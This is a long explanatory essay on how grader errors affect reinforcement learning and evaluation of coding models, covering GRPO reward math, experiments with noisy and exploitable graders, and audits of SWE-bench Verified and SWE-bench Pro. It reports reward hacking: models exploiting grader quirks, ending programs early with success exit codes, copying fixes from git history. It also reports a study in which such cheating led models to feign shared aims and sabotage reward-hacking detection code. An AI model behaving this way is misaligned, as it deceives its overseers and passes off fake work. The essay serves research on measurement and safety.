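The same grader gives very different results on easy and hard tasks:

| True pass rate | Pass rate the builder sees | Share of accepted attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 23% | 17% |
| 10% | 14% | 32% |
| 3% | 7.7% | 63% |
| 0% | 5% | 100% |

At a true pass rate of 3%, 1,000 attempts include 30 correct ones and 970 wrong ones. On average, the grader accepts 28.5 of the correct attempts and 48.5 of the wrong ones. Because it accepts 5% of wrong attempts, an impossible task has a measured pass rate of about 5%, and a builder could mistake it for a hard but solvable one.

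If the errors are random, the model can still learn from the 3% task, because the false passes average out over enough attempts. Each kind of wrong fix passes only one time in twenty, so its average advantage is slightly negative (−0.027 without the division), while a correct fix averages +0.873.

Bad tests, by contrast, give the same wrong fix the same result every time. In the Amaranth task, the one-line alias always passes and other wrong fixes always fail. Suppose the 5% of wrong attempts that pass all use a trick like the alias. Each one gets +0.923, the same as an accepted correct fix, so GRPO reinforces both. If both become more common at the same rate until every attempt passes, 63% of the attempts will be wrong. The FPR will have risen from 5% to 100% and J will have fallen to 0, even though the tests haven't changed.

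In Rad and colleagues' model, when several kinds of solution earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually takes over. They derive this for correct solutions, but a wrong fix that always passes earns the same reward as a correct one. By the same argument, the wrong fix should take over if it starts out more common than the correct one.

### Experiments with random errors

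Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming tasks with randomly corrupted scores. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But at the end of training, accuracy was still lower with errors than without them. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy at a J of 0.3 as 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. So J alone didn't determine final accuracy, even when the errors were random.

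Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, a public dataset, with the share of tests passed as the reward. Each time a problem came up, they reversed every test result for the whole group of rollouts with a fixed probability. Without errors, the model scored 89.0% on 90 other problems late in training. It stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, and lost 2.0 points at 30%. At 40% and above, the score dropped substantially.

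Later papers cite this study for a tolerance of about 15%, but its revised version doesn't claim any general threshold. Even at 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing whole groups is also a fairly mild error. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so at a 20% rate, four groups train the model in the right direction for every one that trains it in the wrong direction. Reversing individual rollouts at a rate of only 10% lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while reversing whole groups at the same rate lowered it to 89.1%. The 86.4% figure comes from only two runs. The difference may come from groups in which every attempt fails. Reversing all eight results in such a group still leaves eight equal rewards and no training signal, but reversing one creates a single false pass with an advantage of +2.65.

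Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether extra compute could make up for random grader errors. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a dataset of school math problems, using 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per problem. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the scores, setting separate rates for correct and wrong answers. More rollouts raised accuracy but did not close the gap between training with and without errors. They also concluded that false negatives do more harm than false positives.

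The researchers' own results weaken both conclusions. In extra runs with equal rates of both errors, the larger model did better with 30% errors and 64 rollouts than with no errors and four rollouts. Sixteen times as many rollouts made up for the errors, although a lab with an accurate grader could also use the extra rollouts. The formula fitted to the main results also has no term for rollouts changing the effect of errors, so it would show the same gap at any number of rollouts, whatever the data.

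The claim about false negatives depends on the same formula. For the larger model, the formula predicts that the best rate of false positives alone would raise final accuracy by 8.5 points, and the best rate of false negatives alone would raise it by 7.9. These gains are nearly equal, and a formula that predicts such large gains from errors may fit poorly when error rates are near zero. For the smaller model, it predicts that 30% false positives would lower accuracy by 6.1 points and 30% false negatives would lower it by 2.1, which is the opposite of the headline claim. The researchers ran each setting only once, which isn't enough to establish which error is worse.

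It doesn't refute the theory either, because Rad and colleagues' prediction is for unlimited training, and these models were trained on the data only once. However, Gupta and Joshi note that when training penalizes drifting from the starting model, as it did here, the theory predicts that final accuracy depends on J. In that case, longer training might never close the gap.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

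In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built persistent errors into a grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with an accurate grader.

Persistent false negatives mostly just slowed training. In one version, the grader rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format. The models stopped using the format and then improved almost as much as they would have without the grader error.

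Persistent false positives did more damage. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, one model stalled at 64.3% accuracy when the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The models changed how they answered, beyond adding the rewarded word. In the "Certainly" run, the model opened with the word and then did mostly sound arithmetic. Once every answer contained the word, every answer earned full reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from. In the "python" run, the model wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the program's output. That style was worse than ordinary working, so reinforcing it destroyed an ability the model already had.

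The error rate at the start of training did not reliably predict how much the grader's errors harmed the models. In another version, the grader accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one, and the models stalled. When the researchers accepted near misses on one side only, the grader made fewer errors at first, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, apparently because the reward pushed the model towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

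Plesner and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used a language model as a judge to predict, without running the code, whether it would pass its tests. Qwen3 8B reached 87.1% when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and fell to 65.2% by the end of training, while the judge's reward kept rising. They did only one training run with each judge and didn't identify what the model had learned to exploit.

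### Weak tests in real datasets

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied tests that people actually train on, whereas the researchers in the arithmetic experiments designed the errors themselves. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and a later project, MBPP+, generated about a hundred more for each. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems for 400 steps, five times with the original tests as the grader and five times with the extra tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and thresholds before collecting the data.

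The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. But on 292 held-out problems scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained with the extra tests. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable.

Part of the explanation is that much of the extra reward didn't go to bad code. Of the 2,821 attempts that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, Zhang judged 48% to be truly wrong. Many of the others failed because an extra test was faulty, used an invalid input or ran into a time limit.

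The remaining wrong programs also had little in common. On the problem that produced the most of them, all 55 were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was false according to the extra tests. Training still didn't make false passes more common, even when Zhang continued it to 800 steps. The model seems to have kept making mistakes it would have made anyway, without learning a general way to exploit the tests.

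Two other models of about the same size gave similar results. But training improved the main model by only 2.3–2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems and 1.6–1.7 points on the other held-out set. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average gain, so the results don't rule out a loss that matters to someone trying to maximize the gain from training.

Attempts sampled before training can warn builders which problems are likely to produce false passes. Zhang drew 16 attempts per problem from the untrained model and looked for false passes, which passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On problems with at least one false pass in that sample, 46% of the rewarded attempts in training were false passes, compared with 2% on the other problems.

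Snowflake's repository experiments with the Arctic-SWE training system are closer to what coding agents do, and there the better tests clearly led to better results. In one comparison, the researchers trained on 7,500 tasks that had passed their audit, and separately on 7,500 that had passed standard validation but failed the audit. They matched the mix of source datasets in the two sets. Training on the tasks that passed the audit gave scores 1.3 to 7.5 points higher on held-out problems at all five checkpoints.

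That margin probably overstates what an audit would add to an ordinary dataset, because every task in the comparison set had failed the audit. 42% of the validated tasks in the data Snowflake started with were good enough to keep. The failed tasks also had many kinds of fault, including incorrect reference solutions and tests that reject correct fixes.

Snowflake's other comparison, the pair of runs mentioned earlier, is more precise. Both runs used the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original loose tests and the other with strengthened ones. The stronger tests produced a better model at all five checkpoints, and their model after 200 steps was better than any the original tests produced in 350 steps. Because the tasks were identical, the difference must come from the tests or from chance. Snowflake reports no repeated runs or confidence intervals, and the five checkpoints are weaker evidence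 than five separate pairs of runs would be, because each checkpoint builds on the one before it.

### How far persistence explains the disagreement

Gupta and Joshi argue that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The experiments fit that better than a simple division into random and persistent errors:

| Study | Does the grader accept the same wrong work every time? | Can one habit earn false rewards on many tasks? | Effect on true performance |
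|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, reversed groups | no | no | small losses up to 30% |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues, reversed answers | no | no | mostly lower after a fixed amount of training |
| Egashira and colleagues, false positives | yes | yes | stalls or collapses |
| Zhang, original MBPP tests | yes | apparently not | no clear loss on average |
| Snowflake, loose repository tests | yes | perhaps | lower at every checkpoint |

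Randomly reversing the grader's verdicts can be fairly harmless, while a single word that the grader always accepts ruins a model, because only the second error is persistent. Persistence doesn't explain why Zhang and Snowflake got different results, since both used real tests that accept the same wrong code every time.

The amount of bad grading may account for part of that difference. Zhang's check flagged 77 of the 250 training problems, or 31%, whereas an audit had flagged all 4,889 of Snowflake's tasks. The effect of a weaker signal could also be easier to see in Snowflake's results, because its smaller model improved by about 18 points on SWE-bench Verified in the main runs.

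The kind of mistake may matter as well. A wrong answer to a short MBPP problem is usually specific to that problem. On repository tasks, an agent can fix only the case described in the issue and leave the general bug in place, and loose tests will reward that on one task after another. The agent could then learn a habit of making partial fixes, much as the arithmetic model learned to write "Certainly". Snowflake's results are consistent with this, but the company hasn't reported whether partial fixes became more common. Using Zhang's design on repository tasks, with several runs for each set of tests, would check this directly.

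### Correcting for known errors

If a lab knew its grader's error rates, it could adjust the rewards to correct for them. Replacing each reward *r* with (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) gives correct attempts an average reward of 1 and wrong attempts an average of 0. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, the reward for a pass becomes 1.06 and the reward for a failure becomes −0.06.

Making that change before GRPO computes the advantages has no effect, because the group still contains only two values, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as before. Published methods therefore apply their corrections after that step, according to Gupta and Joshi. Reported gains with real graders range from about one to seven points. These methods assume that errors depend only on whether an attempt is right. They failed in an experiment where the wrong reference answers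 came from the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. The algorithm can't use an average error rate to distinguish a pass that came from an alias from one that came from a real rename.

Another approach is to recheck some of the grader's scores. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that more than 38% of the mathematics answers a rule-based grader had rejected were correct. Having a small model recheck the rejections improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% longer. This method can't correct false positives, because the small model checks only rejected answers.

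Egashira and colleagues swapped in an accurate grader on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn most stalls into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse took one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that triggered the errors and learned to combine it with correct work. A coding lab could similarly run a slow, thorough test suite on some training steps, but the arithmetic experiments don't show how often it would need to.

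### Habits that outlast the task

The scores in these studies measure how many problems a model can solve. Graders may also affect how the model solves them. Mechanize's engineers believe that bad training data teaches models to write bad code, partly by making them guess what the tests require and neglect whatever the tests don't cover.

The job application form from earlier shows how this could happen. If two of eight rollouts happen to choose the unstated ID that the test checks for, they get +1.73, and correct solutions with other IDs get −0.58. Over thousands of such tasks, a model could get better at predicting the names that developers use in their tests. It might also add the same feature under several names so that one of them matches. A rollout that also stops the pop-up from losing the user's text gets no extra reward if no test drags the mouse. The additional work can lower the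 reward if it uses up turns or breaks something else.

This is an inference by practitioners at Mechanize, who look at what models do wrong and reason back to how labs probably trained them. They did not compare models trained on fair and unfair tests. Ege Erdil also explains careless code in a way that doesn't involve graders. He says that models handle unusual user behaviour well when many programmers have already solved the problem in public code, because the models saw those solutions in pretraining. On an unfamiliar system, they have to imagine what users will do, and they are bad at that. His colleague Max Niederman gives the example of designing an API, the set of functions one program offers to others. Erdil says a developer who needs the API knows what would make it useless, while a model tends to produce something like the APIs it has seen. Loose tests may therefore not have caused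 this weakness, even if they fail to correct it.

There is better evidence that models adapt to a grader's quirks. In Egashira and colleagues' most extreme test, the grader rejected every answer written in English, even when the arithmetic was right. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then got better at the arithmetic, so these habits were hard to notice from their accuracy. A coding model that has learned to guess test names could likewise score well on a benchmark, especially if the benchmark's tests have the same fault.

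Fine-tuning a model on another model's attempts can also pass on that model's habits. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned six models on another model's attempts, only 1.2% of which involved cheating. In later reinforcement learning, two of the six began cheating within 100 steps, and the share of tasks they actually solved collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their real performance only levelled off. Labs that collect passing attempts for fine-tuning should therefore remove those that passed by cheating, even if there are only a few.

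### From cheating on tests to sabotage

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks could change a model's behaviour far beyond coding. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either through extra training on made-up documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones where the tricks would work. One trick was to end the program early with an exit code that the grader counted as success.

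Around the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also began to do worse on tests of misalignment, meaning behaviour that pursues harmful goals or works against the people in charge of the model. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims, though nobody had trained it to do any of this. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

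Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in similar conversations. The model often remained misaligned on agentic tasks, so an evaluation limited to chat would have missed the problem.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied situations in safety training, and inoculation prompting. The LeetCode experiments in the previous section used inoculation prompting to prevent cheating itself, with mixed results, but here it was meant to stop cheating from spreading to other behaviour. When the prompt said during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable, the model still cheated on more than 99% of attempts, but misalignment fell by 75–90%. The researchers think that a model usually associates cheating with being a bad actor more generally, and that permission weakens the association.

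The experiment shows that cheating can spread this way, but not how often it does in ordinary training. The researchers made sure the model knew the tricks and picked environments where those tricks worked. A lab that blocks them and reads its transcripts would give a model much less practice at cheating.

It is also unclear whether ordinary grader errors carry the same risk. Zhang notes that wrong programs that slip past weak tests look like honest attempts, so they lack the deliberate cheating that seems to matter in Anthropic's result. A model that gets full marks for the page-freezing password form has no sign that it did anything improper. This argument is plausible but has no direct evidence, because Zhang didn't test the models for misalignment.

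Fixing the grader later may not undo what a model has learned. Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which the cheating rate fell to 3% once the reward was accurate, but the model kept the ability to cheat. A low cheating rate after the grader is fixed therefore doesn't show that the model would rarely cheat under another weak grader.

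## Using the same graders to measure models

Labs run evaluations to find out whether training has worked. The graders in these evaluations can make the same mistakes as the graders used in training. A wrong reward changes the model's weights directly, while a wrong evaluation score can lead researchers to keep the worse of two models or drop a method that worked.

### How scores steer researchers

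Max Niederman of Mechanize describes an inner loop, in which the training algorithm adjusts the weights, and an outer loop, in which researchers use evaluation scores to adjust the algorithm, its settings and the data. According to his colleague Ege Erdil, teams try many training methods in parallel and sometimes merge the resulting weights, so a lab has a slightly different checkpoint (a saved version of the model) every day. Without a score it can trust, a team could go badly wrong while thinking its method was working. Users also choose between models, but they have perhaps ten options at most and mostly rely on scores that others have published.

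Suppose a lab compares two sets of training tasks. One teaches the model to check unusual user behaviour, such as the mouse drag that closes a pop-up. The other teaches it to guess the names that developers' tests look for. If the evaluation also uses developers' tests, the model trained on the second set will probably score higher, and the lab will use that set for the next training run, which carries the mistake into every later checkpoint.

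### What repeated runs can and can't reduce

Suppose a model attempts each of 200 tasks once and passes 70%. Even with a perfect grader, another 200 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures this uncertainty. For a pass rate *p* on *N* tasks it is

√(p(1 − p) / N) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the model's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 76%.

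Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of this error. Prediction noise arises because a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Data noise arises because a different selection of tasks might be easier or harder. If the model attempts each task *K* times, the standard error becomes

√((D + R / K) / N)

where *D* is the variance in true pass rates between tasks and *R* is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Repeated runs reduce only the prediction noise, and more tasks reduce both.

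At one extreme, a model always passes 140 of the tasks and never passes the other 60, so a second run adds no information. At the other, it has a 70% chance on every task, and only prediction noise matters. The table gives the standard error in points for these extremes and for a model halfway between them:

| Tasks and runs | Each task always passes or always fails | Halfway between | Every task passes 70% of the time |
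|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, once | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 200 tasks, 5 times | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 tasks, once | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 200 tasks, 20 times | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 4,000 tasks, once | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

For the same number of rollouts, running new tasks is never worse than repeating old ones. Labs still repeat tasks because a good new task costs much more than another attempt at an old one.

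Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the prediction noise on SWE-bench Verified. They ran three open models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, and repeated each combination ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

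Runs still varied at temperature zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token, because the servers' arithmetic differs slightly from run to run. On one task from the web framework Django, two such runs produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file and the other searched a whole folder, and only the second solved the task.

This noise also inflates the score of the checkpoint chosen as the best. If a researcher scores ten equally good checkpoints once each, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score will be 2.3 points too high on average. Running that checkpoint again and reporting only the new score removes the bias.

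Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the same standard deviation, a researcher needs nine runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point improvement, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement. That calculation ignores data noise, so the runs would show which model is better on those 500 tasks, but not necessarily on similar tasks. One of their models scored 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. Its total standard error for a single run was about 2.2 points by the formula above, and ten runs would reduce it only to 1.9.

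Comparing two models on the same tasks removes much of the data noise, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Wang shows this with SWE-bench Verified scores from two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated showed no meaningful difference. Comparing them task by task gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

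In that comparison the data noise was about a sixth of the prediction noise, so repeated runs greatly reduced the total noise. This supports Erdil's claim that labs need dozens of attempts per task to compare successive checkpoints. Repeated runs would help less when comparing models from different companies if those models tend to fail on different tasks.

These formulas treat tasks as independent, but the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects. A model that is good at Django will do better on every Django task, so the set provides less information than 500 tasks from 500 projects would. Wang doesn't correct for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small.

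### Errors that don't average out

With enough runs and tasks, a score settles on whatever the grader gives on average, which can be far from the truth. Take a grader that accepts 85% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. A model that gets 60% of its attempts right will score 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 5% = 53%, and the same sum gives the other rows:

| Truly correct | Measured score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
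| 60% | 53% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 100% | 85% |

A 20-point difference between two models shrinks to 16 points, and a perfect model appears to fail 15% of its tasks. Researchers who see a score of 85% may spend months trying to fix the remaining failures, although the model can only score higher by matching the grader's mistakes.

The ranking would be correct if the two error rates were the same for every model, but they often differ. Suppose model A gets 80% of attempts right and the grader accepts 85% of those. Model B gets 75% right, but it's better at guessing the names used in the tests, so the grader accepts 95% of its correct attempts. If the grader also accepts 5% of each model's wrong attempts, A scores 69% and B scores 72.5%.

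A lab can have people check a sample of attempts from each model, estimate the rates from that sample, and then correct the scores. But if the sample has 100 correct attempts and the grader accepted 85 of them, the estimated acceptance rate has its own standard error of about 3.6 percentage points.

The harness can also change the ranking. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the open model Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in a minimal harness and 34.9% in one called R2E-Gym. A second model, which had trained in R2E-Gym, scored 31.4% in the minimal harness and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. The two models were about equal in R2E-Gym but 32 points apart in the minimal harness, and repeating the runs in R2E-Gym alone would not have revealed that gap.

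Published scores are hard to compare unless the same evaluator produced them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, first checked that it could reproduce OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's harness. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also documents the hardware used, because hardware can affect results.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to fix known faults in the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the final set contains 500 of them. OpenAI announced the set in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

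OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

| Result | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
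| Tests check behaviour the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total with serious faults | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task, the model must change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code so that it reads type hints, which are notes about what kind of data the code handles. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so they crash on a working solution that has no function of that name. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The tests check all three fixes, but the description mentions only one of the bugs.

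The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly reports the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model struggled with, and models struggle partly because some tests are unfair, so the rate should be much higher among those problems than among the rest. If the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) had serious faults. The other 362 are unlikely to have tests that reject nearly everything, since o3 kept passing them. But their tests could easily accept wrong solutions, and auditing the problems a model fails is a poor way to find such tests.

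A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement, so little room remained for models to improve without solving faulty problems.

### Remembered answers

A model can pass an unfair test if it has already seen the developers' solution. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff had judged almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 points on a 500-problem set, slightly more than the total rise in scores over the previous six months. For one of the problems, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

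To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had the description, the tests and the reference solution, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. One model judged how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the solution itself. Gemini reproduced one description and its fix from the problem's ID alone, and Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

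This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. It doesn't show how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples and not the share of problems that each model remembered. A model may also remember a fix only in response to clever prompting that an ordinary evaluation wouldn't use. But this kind of check might miss a model that learned from the release notes which setting to add and can't recite the fix.

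It's also hard to say how much prior knowledge is unfair. An engineer who has used Django for years knows a lot about it too, and employers pay partly for that knowledge. Remembering the exact fix is different, because it won't help with the next bug.

The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to call the benchmark contaminated, since contamination can make rivals look better, especially open models. But OpenAI's own model was among those that had memorized answers, and the faulty tests are public, so anyone can check them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though Epoch still runs 484 of its problems.

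### The replacement lasted five months

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 projects, divided into a public set, a held-out set and a commercial set drawn from startups' private code. Most of the open-source projects use licences that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Scale Labs argues on its *SWE-Bench Pro* page that these licences make companies less likely to have trained on the code. It also says that people checked the tests and wrote requirements that the original issues lacked.

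The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems that used Claude to analyse the tests. The most common fault was that tests barely checked the requested feature. One task is to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, yet both tests supply an email address. In another project, the developers had mistakenly made an "is not one of" rule behave like "is one of", and the benchmark copied tests that pass only with this mistake. A commenter who audited the whole set considered 15–24% of the problems unsolvable.

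In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. By then the best score on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the task statements, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 problems. Agents then investigated each flagged problem and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken problems (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged problem and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public set is broken.

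Unlike the 59.4%, these figures are shares of the whole public set. But nobody gave the 445 unflagged problems the same review. If even one in ten of them is broken, the total rises to between 33% and 40%. The reviewers may also have been too strict, since they saw only problems that the filter had flagged. Mixing some unflagged problems into the review would have measured both errors.

The two reviews differed most on loose tests. The engineers named them as the most common fault for 9.4% of the set, and the agents for 4.1%. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which reveal overly strict tests much better than loose ones. This would fit the LessWrong audit, which found mostly loose tests in its random sample.

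Models can pass some problems labelled "broken". If no model could pass the 200 the agents identified, the highest possible score would be 72.6%. Leaving out the 30 or so with loose tests raises that limit to about 77%, still below the score of 80.3%. So either models passed some unfair problems by guessing, remembering or copying, or some of those problems were fairer than the audit concluded. Copying played a part, since Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14 points when Jain closed off the git history and most of the web.

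### Keeping evaluation tasks and graders out of training

Contamination occurs when a lab trains a model on its evaluation tasks, whether deliberately or by accident. The model's score then no longer shows how it will do on new tasks. Removing the exact tasks from the reinforcement learning set is easy. Removing every task from the same projects is safer, because a model can learn a project's code and naming habits from a different bug. Pretraining data is much harder to clean, because excluding those projects would remove widely used code, such as Django, that a coding model should learn from.

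OpenAI recommends protecting published tasks with a password and filtering training data for canary strings, which are unique markers that benchmark builders put in their files. Filtering works only if every lab does it and every copy keeps the marker. Even then, an agent may find the answers while working on a task. Jain describes an agent that came across an online copy of a benchmark that included the hidden tests and reference solutions.

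A private set avoids most of this, unless a vendor has sold the tasks to several labs, some of which may train on them. A lab can still use a shared set to compare its own checkpoints, because it knows what it trained on, but it can't safely use that set to compare its models with a competitor's.

If the training and evaluation graders share a weakness, a model's score can rise without real improvement, even when the tasks are separate. Suppose a model's true success rate stays at 60% throughout training, but it learns to write partial fixes that the tests accept, so the share of its wrong attempts that pass rises from 5% to 25%. If the tests still accept 85% of correct attempts, its score rises from 53% to 61%. An evaluation with new tasks and the same style of test will show this eight-point gain, while one that also tests for partial fixes will show no change.

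Stephen Yang of Mechanize thinks something like this has happened with web browsers. Models are very good at writing browser features that pass the Web Platform Tests, a large public test suite, and he presumes that labs have used that suite as a grader in training. Models do much worse on a public test suite for Game Boy Advance emulators, which labs have had less reason to train on. Yang is guessing about what labs do, and models have also seen far more code and documentation for browsers than for these emulators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the grader.

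Zhang's experiment with weak Python tests took a better approach by scoring both groups of models on the stricter tests at the end, whichever tests they had trained on. Comparing their training rewards would have made it look as though the weak tests produced much better models.

Researchers can also overfit to an evaluation without training on it. If they try 50 settings and keep whichever scores best, some of the improvement will come from luck or quirks of those tasks. A lab can guard against this by holding back another set of tasks and running it only before important decisions.

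### Why fixed test sets stop being informative

As models improve, faulty tasks make up a larger share of their failures. A model that scores 30% on SWE-bench Verified fails 350 problems, and the 82 faulty ones can account for at most 23% of those failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95, and the faulty ones could account for up to 86%. The real share is lower because models pass some of the faulty problems, but those passes are also a warning sign.

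Easy tasks also lose their value for comparing models. If two models each pass 95% of the tasks, at least 90% of the tasks are ones both pass, so they can't distinguish between the models. Similarly, a GRPO group provides no training signal when every attempt passes. Solutions to older tasks have had more time to spread into training data.

An old benchmark can still be useful for weaker models. Snowflake and Huang et al. used SWE-bench Verified to compare versions of small models that solved between a quarter and two thirds of its tasks. The versions being compared had the same pretraining and were graded by the same faulty tests, so many of the errors cancel out, unless one version has learned to guess what the tests check for.

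Evaluators of frontier models have had to keep switching benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI didn't name a successor to SWE-bench Pro. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already replaced it with DeepSWE in June, after finding that some models copied fixes from the git history, and the switch changed the order of its ranking.

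Some projects add new tasks continually. Badertdinov and colleagues cite SWE-bench-Live and their own earlier SWE-rebench, which collect recent GitHub issues that existing models are unlikely to have seen. But this month's issues may be harder than last month's, so evaluators have to rerun older models on the new tasks before comparing them with newer models. They also have less time to audit each batch.

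Another approach is to write new tasks by hand and keep most of them secret. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) has 100 tasks that practising engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects, and it keeps 76 of them private. The typical request is 148 words long, and its reference solution changes 471 lines. The graders give partial credit, but they also include conditions that an attempt must meet, which reflect what a project's developers would refuse to merge. Every reference solution scores 1, while the untouched code and a change that does nothing score 0. Nearly half the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grader has to classify correctly.

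Seven models attempted each of the 100 tasks five times. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. More runs would reduce the noise from variation between attempts at the same task, but with only 100 tasks, the noise from the choice of tasks might still hide a real difference of that size.

Pigott chose the final tasks because current frontier models found them difficult. This leaves room for improvement, but it can also favour tasks with faulty graders. Faulty graders were far more common among the SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang and colleagues' small model never solved. The extra control patches should catch some of these faults, but more than half of Pigott's tasks lack these patches.

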